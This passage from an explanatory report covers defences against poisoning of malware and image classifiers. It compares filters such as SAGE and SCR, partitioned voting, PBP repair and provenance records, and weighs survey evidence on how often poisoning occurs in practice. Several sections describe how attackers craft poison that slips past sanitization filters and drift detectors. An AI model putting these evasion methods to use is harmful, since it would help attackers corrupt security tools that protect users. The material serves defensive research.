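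Companies that build malware detectors often have some files they trust, and Severi and colleagues note that a company can combine a small set of its own vetted files with purchased data. A defender can use trusted data to compare whole models, as with the distilled reference model for network detectors, or to compare individual samples.

SAGE, published in October 2026, uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned data. In their main experiments, Han and colleagues used 22 pictures, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two known to be poisoned. A neural network trained on a separate image collection converts every picture into a row of numbers z. SAGE then estimates the probability that picture i is poisoned:

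$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

The sum runs over the verified pictures. The label g is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, "sim" is the cosine similarity that face matchers use, and τ controls how strongly the closest pictures dominate. SAGE removes a picture if the result is at least 0.5. With τ at 13, a picture that has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all the clean ones gets 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the clean ones is 0.75, it gets 0.41 and stays. (The paper's appendix gives τ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another. At 3.5, SAGE would keep both pictures.)

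In attacks on CIFAR-10 aimed at a single test image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 100% without a defence. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean, but it never removed more than 2% of the data. A competing method, EPIC, achieved a similar result against one attack by discarding 40% of the training set, and most of the images it discarded were clean.

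SAGE was less effective against backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from roughly 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On a second image dataset, it found only half of the poisoned data, but this still cut one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

SAGE needs two confirmed poisoned samples, which are difficult to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned pictures that had been subtly changed but kept their labels. A malware team might obtain confirmed samples by investigating an incident, so SAGE seems more suited to cleaning up after an attack than to discovering one. SAGE also discarded several times as many clean pictures when Han and colleagues drew its clean examples at random instead of evenly from each class.

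SCR, from November 2026, doesn't require any known poison. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 verified clean pictures per class. For each suspect picture with representation h, they find the mixture of clean pictures from its class that comes closest to it, and subtract that mixture:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,h_j^{\text{clean}}$$

The weights α are nonnegative and add up to 1. Ordinary variation within the class mostly cancels out, and the remainder r should contain whatever the trigger added. Because one large remainder may only mean that an image is unusual, SCR looks for a direction that many remainders in a class share, then flags the images that lie far along it.

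Across twelve backdoor attacks and three image collections, SCR had an average recall above 99.5% and an average false alarm rate below 2%. It flagged nothing in the unpoisoned collections. These results depend on a preliminary check that limits SCR to classes whose shared shift is far stronger than that of other classes. Without the check, SCR flagged 47 to 63% of clean pictures.

That check wouldn't work on a detector with just two classes, harmless and malicious. SCR flags a class only if it exceeds the median by ten times the typical deviation. With two classes, the median lies halfway between them, so the stronger one is never more than one typical deviation above it. A vendor could perhaps sort harmless software into many categories and treat each as a class, but Yang, Huang and colleagues built SCR for images and tested it only on images.

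### When poison is very rare

A 2% false alarm rate is a bigger problem than it looks because poisoned files are rare, as malicious files are in malware scanning. If a training set of one million files contained 150 poisoned ones, a filter with 95% recall and a 2% false alarm rate would catch about 140 of them but also flag about 20,000 clean files.

$$0.95\times150\approx142 \qquad 0.02\times999{,}850\approx20{,}000$$

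The filter removes about 20,000 clean files along with 142 poisoned ones. An analyst who spent five minutes on each removed file would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.014% for half the removed files to be poisoned.

The number of removed files wouldn't reveal the attack either. If the filter's errors are independent, the number of false alarms varies by about 140 from one clean dataset to the next by chance, so an extra 140 removals would look normal.

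The filter may still protect the model. Only seven or eight poisoned files remain, probably too few for most backdoors, and a vendor can usually do without 2% of its data. Removing files does more harm if they are mainly unusual software, because the new model may raise more false alarms on that software. A vendor can limit this harm by setting the removed files aside and testing the finished model on a trusted portion of them.

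### Attackers who know the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied poison designed to pass a filter. They tested five filters. One looked for points far from their class average, one for points far from their neighbours, one for points that fit a trained model poorly, and two for points that lay in unusual directions. None of the older attacks they tried got past these filters.

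One of the two ideas behind Koh and colleagues' attacks is to place poisoned samples close together, as in the TikTok attack that got past Deep k-NN. Six nearly identical emails can get past a filter that removes any sample far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Koh and colleagues also show that, for some simple classifiers, two distinct poisoned points repeated many times can do as much damage as a varied set.

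The second idea targets filters that a small group of poisoned samples can't shift, such as those based on the class average. The attacker searches only among samples that the filter would accept. To save computing time, the attacker can first choose a bad model that fits the training data well, then find samples that would make training produce it. These samples also fit the finished model, so a filter that removes badly fitting samples misses them.

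With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite the filters. These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the classifiers were linear. They do show that a filter's performance against careless attacks is a poor guide to its performance against careful ones. Removing near-duplicates, as Joyce and colleagues did with malware, would make the first idea harder to use.

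Han and colleagues discuss a similar way an attacker could respond to SAGE, by making the poisoned samples less alike, but they didn't test it. This would probably weaken the backdoor, since the model needs a consistent pattern to learn.

### Poisoning the tool that picks files for analysts

Defenders can use a drift detector to select files unlike the old training data and retrain the model on them. Analysts also examine these files, so the detector affects both what people see and what the model learns.

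In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked two drift detectors together with a malware classifier. One detector, CADE, uses a neural network that compresses each file into a short row of numbers and tries to reconstruct the file from it. Training moves the compressed versions of files in the same class closer together, and CADE measures how far a new file is from the nearest class centre. The other detector, Transcendent, multiplies a file's fit to its predicted class by one minus its best fit to any other class. A file with fits of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and Transcendent treats low scores as drift.

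In most experiments, the analysts examined the 500 files that had drifted most in a month, out of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. Malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and could submit correctly labelled harmless files containing a trigger.

The strongest triggers succeeded against the classifier alone 87 to 100% of the time, even with just 100 poisoned Windows files. Adding more poison could lower the success rate against the classifier and CADE together. CADE's network has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable so it can reconstruct them, but there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. As poison accumulates, the network moves triggered files outwards, where they look like drift. In one setting, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the poison increased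 from 100 to 1,000 files. The distance fell slightly in a larger network, which had more room.

Evasion also depends on the type of detector. Malware that has been changed too heavily can end up past the centre of the harmless class, in a region with no samples, which CADE treats as drift. Transcendent may treat the same file as safe because it is far from the boundary between the classes. Running both detectors might catch more than either does alone, though Yang, Lie and Papernot didn't test the combination.

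Their high success rates overstate the effect of poisoning. On the Windows files, the strongest alterations fooled an unpoisoned classifier 96 to 100% of the time, so poisoning added nothing. The experiment also favoured the attacker because every newly added training file was poisoned.

A drift detector can't reliably identify the poison either. Yudin and colleagues found poisoned and genuinely new samples spread throughout CADE's compressed space, so distance alone couldn't separate them. An analyst who receives the 500 most unusual files still has to work out why each one is unusual.

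### Votes that come with a guarantee

A defender can also leave the poison in and limit its influence. A textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, citing Levine and Feizi (2021) among others, describes dividing the training data into subsets and training a classifier on each, so that an attacker needs more poison to corrupt them all. If a fixed rule assigns each sample to only one subset based on the sample's contents, adding a poisoned sample can change at most one classifier.

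The models vote on each new file. If the winning verdict has n₁ votes and the other has n₂, the result is certain to survive this many added samples:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose eight of 11 models classify a file as malicious and three as harmless. Two poisoned samples can flip at most two votes, so the majority would still classify the file as malicious, six to five. Three poisoned samples could reverse the result. The formula gives r = 2, and this holds for any trigger, any label and any amount of attacker knowledge.

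Splitting the data among voting models leaves each model with little to train on. To guarantee that 150 poisoned samples in a million cannot change a verdict, the defender needs at least 301 models that all agree, each trained on about 3,300 samples. For 6,000 poisoned programs in EMBER's 600,000, the same guarantee requires 12,001 unanimous models with 50 programs each, far too few to learn from. The calculation assumes that one poisoned sample can control a model, so voting may resist more poison in practice than it guarantees.

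The guarantee also applies to each verdict separately. When the models are nearly split on a file, that file gets little or no protection, and this often happens with new malware.

### Repairing a model after training

Sometimes the defender has a finished model and no longer has all the training data. *PBP* (2025) repairs malware classifiers in this situation. Many neural networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's output a using its average μ and variance σ² (δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

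$$\hat a=\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}}$$

A neuron in a backdoored network may produce one range of outputs for ordinary files and another for files containing the trigger, so its outputs become a mixture of two distributions. PBP adjusts the averages and variances in the network's layers to make it behave more like a clean network. It needs only a small portion of the training data, and it worked against *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the selective Android backdoor that had got past earlier defences. Nguyen, who presented the work, described an attacker who poisons no more than about 1% of the data and keeps the labels correct.

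PBP doesn't depend on how the attacker built the trigger, which is an advantage over searching for rare values. But it can't repair EMBER's decision trees, because they have no neurons or normalisation layers. Retraining a tree model took Anderson and Roth only hours, so a vendor that still has clean data can retrain from scratch.

### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows who supplied each sample, when it arrived, who or what labelled it, and which models trained on it. If an analyst confirms that one file is poisoned, the vendor can use the record to find other files from the same account or upload batch, remove them all, and retrain the affected models. Records also let the vendor cap how much any one source contributes, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports.

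A cryptographic hash can show whether downloaded data has changed. Han and colleagues cite research showing that attackers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million images on the web, by buying expired domains that the list still pointed to. This would have given them control of about 40,000 images. If the list had included a hash of each original image, anyone downloading a replacement would have noticed the mismatch.

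A hash can't show whether the original data was already poisoned, and a record of the uploader helps little when the uploader is anonymous or has used many stolen accounts. Malware feeds have both problems. Still, provenance records are the main defence when the poison isn't in the defender's data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that filters work against many attacks that use false labels and fixed image patches. For tampered model files and pre-trained components, they call for provenance controls and checks of the model.

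### Which method suits which attack

| Attack | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered samples with false labels | Nested training | Groups of similar false labels |
| Backdoor with rare trigger values | Isolation Forest | Values that are common in harmless files |
| Backdoor with common trigger values | Clustering on selected features | Misses much of the poison |
| Further poison from a known attack | Comparison with confirmed samples, as in SAGE | Tested only on images |
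| A handful of samples with an unknown target | Voting by models trained on separate subsets | Each model has little data |
| Backdoor in a finished neural network | PBP | Doesn't apply to decision trees |
| Poison in a downloaded dataset or model | Provenance records and hashes | A dishonest original publisher |

A malware-detection vendor that uses decision trees has fewer options than the table suggests, because PBP doesn't apply and nobody has tested SAGE or SCR on program files. It should start by recording sources and limiting each one's share of the data, since both measures work without assumptions about the trigger. Adding Isolation Forest takes little computation and forces attackers to use less conspicuous values. Clustering can then search for poisoned samples with those values, but judging by the EMBER results, it would leave more than half of them in place.

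## How often these attacks happen outside the laboratory

Nearly all measured success rates for data poisoning come from experiments, and specialists disagree about how often it happens in practice. Some rank it among the leading threats, because security tools train on data from strangers and a successful backdoor doesn't change a tool's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Others reply that published attacks require access that few criminals have, and that disguising a file or stealing a password is easier.

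### What companies fear

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. They asked which attack on machine learning would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoors, which were a separate option. Only two chose adversarial examples, a form of evasion. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation had only one choice.)

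The question was about potential damage, so the answers don't show that anyone had suffered an attack. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and called attacks on machine learning "futuristic". Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked high partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abusive messages within a day.

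Later surveys have the same limitation. In October 2026, the consulting firm PwC published a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders. Data poisoning was near the top of their list of AI threats, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026). *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that security leaders felt least prepared for attacks on AI systems.

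Recent academic evidence is thin. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a cybersecurity background worried more about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result hints that the level of worry a survey finds depends on who takes it.

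### What companies say has happened

According to IO, a company that sells compliance software, 26% of UK and US organisations surveyed in a 2025 poll had been hit by data poisoning in the past year. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) gives the sample as 3,001 security managers, so about 780 of them reported poisoning.

An earlier survey shows why such answers need checking. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers then asked for a description.

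| What the description contained | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, staff at a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. Two of the three evasion reports involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately.

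Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. If the sample were random, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5%, still far below 26%. AI use grew a great deal between the surveys, and some of the vague answers may have referred to real poisoning. But IO's figure would be much more convincing if its respondents had described what happened.

It is also doubtful that so many managers could have known their systems had been poisoned. In the 2020 interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. IO's respondents reported poisoning more often than deepfake or cloning incidents (26% against 20%), even though deepfake fraud is far better documented. Some respondents probably counted suspected attacks, bad data or malicious downloads as poisoning.

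### Attackers in papers and in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for the sceptics. A gradient describes how a model's output changes when each input value changes slightly. Many published attacks use it to find the most effective change to the input. The team examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% covered only neural networks and 63% tested on images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real systems.

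Attackers have more defences to get past in real systems than in laboratory ones. Facebook's spam defences first look for automated activity, then check whether the account is fake or stolen, then look for unusual behaviour, and finally use models to judge the content itself. A spammer who had poisoned a content model would still have to pass the earlier checks, and usually couldn't tell which check had blocked a post.

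Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence from real attacks is the set of 100 doctored phishing pages described earlier, whose makers used simple tricks. The team acknowledges that it can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. The sample came from pages the detector was unsure about, so it may omit the most successful evasions. The detector would have confidently classified a page that fooled it completely as harmless, and the analysts would never have seen it. The study also examined inputs to a trained model, so it provides no direct evidence about poisoning.

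The economic argument applies to poisoning more directly. If an attack costs C and succeeds with probability p, the attacker spends on average

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{C}{p}$$

If a poisoning campaign cost $20,000 and had a 10% chance of producing a working backdoor (both figures are invented), each success would cost $200,000 on average. A year of the EvilTokens phishing service cost $7,500, so the backdoor would have to be extremely valuable to compete, perhaps by protecting years of malware releases.

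Researchers rarely estimate such costs. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues note that only three of the 88 papers gave an attack's cost in dollars, and none of the three counted human labour. The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued in 2022 that the expensive part of evasion is building a tool that makes varied attacks that share no obvious trait. A poisoner needs something similar. AI coding agents now do much of this engineering, so the cost argument has probably weakened, though cheaper engineering also helps attackers who choose evasion.

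*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same sceptical argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that real-world cases are lacking, so it isn't independent evidence that nothing has changed since 2022.

### Who can reach the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners between April and July 2023 and compared their systems with the assumptions in published attacks. The practitioners' column below shows how much of their training data came from public sources, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how much a stranger could alter. The counts of papers come from a review that mostly covered image recognition.

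| Share of training data altered or alterable | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | at most 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | at most 10.7% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

Most papers therefore assumed a level of access that was uncommon in practice. This criticism applies less to the security experiments, since Severi and colleagues poisoned 1% of a malware dataset and Spelter and colleagues poisoned 0.001% of a traffic dataset. Their less realistic assumptions concern the attacker's knowledge of the features or ability to plant false labels.

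In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of practitioners said third parties couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. A backdoor attacker must also be able to submit inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% reported both kinds of access. Yet at least 42% of those who called their data inaccessible took some of it from public sources, where an attacker might alter it before collection. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned models made by others, which could already contain a backdoor.

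The 4.7% figure probably understates the exposure of security tools. About one in seven respondents worked for cybersecurity companies, and the researchers didn't analyse access by industry. A hospital can train a model using only its own records, but anti-malware vendors depend on files from outsiders. Also, respondents could report only the access routes they knew about.

### What incident collections count

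In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of evasion in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These results don't support Gartner's forecast, but a keyword search misses reports that use other words, and Apruzzese and colleagues don't mention searching for "poisoning".

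MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which includes the VirusTotal incident, had 68 case studies in its July 2026 edition, according to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*. The catalogue rates techniques as "realized", "demonstrated" or "feasible", and training-data poisoning is rated "realized". This rating indicates that attackers have used the technique, but it doesn't measure how often.

ATLAS records exercises as well as crimes. In a 2023 exercise, researchers found more than 8,000 misconfigured private registries, which are online stores for packaged software. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, and the registries exposed more than 1,000 AI models. This is good evidence that attackers had an opportunity, but not that anyone replaced a model. Such cases help defenders see what could go wrong, but because ATLAS includes them, dividing the number of poisoning cases by 68 wouldn't give a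 meaningful rate.

The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news articles and uses AI to write its summaries and classifications. OECD's *AI-Driven Identity Attacks Surpass Stolen Credentials as Top Enterprise Threat* records a report by the identity-security company HYPR as an "AI Incident". OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) covers a survey by the security company Bitdefender, in which 59.2% of respondents reported AI-driven social engineering. The number of entries is a better measure of news coverage than of crime, because one entry can represent a single fraud or thousands of survey answers, some of which may concern frauds the monitor has already logged.

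The word "poisoning" causes further confusion because it is also applied to ordinary malware. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported that a model package on the sharing site Hugging Face, with about 244,000 recorded downloads, installed password-stealing malware. The attack changed no training data, but Vectra AI classes it as "artifact poisoning".

Vectra AI also checked several major 2026 reports, including the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook, Stanford's AI Index and a survey by the training organisation SANS, and found no figure for how often poisoning happens.

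### Why few cases would come to light

Public cases are what remains after several steps at which a case can disappear:

$$\text{public cases}=\text{attacks}\times\text{share noticed}\times\text{share traced to poisoning}\times\text{share published}$$

Nobody has measured any of the three shares. If each were one half, every public case would represent eight attacks. If they were 10%, 50% and 10%, every public case would represent 200. Five known cases could therefore represent 40 attacks or 1,000.

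Victims probably recognise few backdoor attacks. Every malware classifier misses some files, so a company cleaning up an infection has little reason to suspect the vendor's training data. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident.

Poisoning is hard to identify because accidental faults can look the same. One respondent in the 2022 survey described a model that got worse after one malware family took up too much of its training data. A badly configured filter was the cause, though it looked like poisoning. A vendor that finds an attack may not disclose it, since doing so would worry customers and reveal to the attacker what the vendor had discovered.

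Vectra AI argues that poisoning should leave evidence because attackers must first gain write access to the data, and that break-in shows up in ordinary security logs. This is true of a company's internal datasets but not of spam reports or malware uploads, which the provider accepts from anyone.

Under-reporting is a less convincing explanation for why so few poisoning attacks with visible damage are known. Microsoft's false alarms in 2013 affected customers within a day, and Google noticed the mass campaigns against Gmail's filter. If attacks on that scale were common, more of them would probably be public. The lack of confirmed backdoors in deployed detectors of malware or intrusions is much weaker evidence that such attacks are rare, because a good backdoor would cause no visible disruption.

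### Identity attacks leave a trail

The owner of a stolen account may notice missing money or strange messages, and a fraudulent loan goes unpaid. Sign-in logs record addresses and devices, and investigators used these records to count the inboxes compromised through EvilTokens and the fraudulent accounts at the Indonesian lender.

Surveys of identity attacks aren't much better than surveys of poisoning. In a 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace, described on the Cloud Security Alliance website, nearly 62% of organisations reported deepfake social engineering or an attempt to fool a biometric check with AI-made video or audio. That is three times IO's figure for deepfake or cloning incidents, though differences in wording, timing and respondents could account for much of the gap. But researchers can check claims about identity attacks against losses, arrests and logs, even if the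 records are incomplete. Darktrace concludes that criminals use AI as a tool more often than they attack it.

Identity attacks are better documented than poisoning attacks, so the difference in how often they happen looks larger than it is. Even so, the documented difference is so large that most organisations should deal with account theft first. A company that trains detectors on public submissions has more reason than most to worry about both.

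### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Each year, vendors could publish how many training samples they examined and, among those they rejected, how many arrived in coordinated batches and how many had labels that analysts later reversed. The total number of rejections would be of little use alone, because most rejected samples are probably duplicates or damaged files. Publishing these figures would reveal little about the vendors' filters.

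Auditors could also search old training sets for groups of harmless files that arrived together and share an unusual combination of values. A common programming tool could produce such a group without any attack, so the evidence of poisoning would be much stronger if malware with the same combination appeared after the model's release. Auditors could then retrain the model without the suspect files and test whether it detected that malware.

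An audit that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found poison. Auditors can estimate this by planting known poison in copies of the data. If they examine n training sets at random, would detect a poisoned one with probability r, and find none, then the share q that is poisoned is, with 95% confidence, at most about

$$q\le\frac{3}{n\,r}$$

If an audit of 30 training sets has a 50% chance of detecting poisoning in each affected set and finds none, up to a fifth of all training sets could still be poisoned. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would require auditing about 600 sets and still finding none. A small audit could therefore confirm that backdoors exist but couldn't show that they are rare.

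Future surveys should ask every respondent who reports poisoning to describe it, as the 2022 study did. Researchers could also search criminal forums for poisoning services, much as the World Economic Forum's review did for face-swapping tools. Advertisements would suggest that the services have customers, although a group that poisoned data only to help its own malware would have no reason to advertise.
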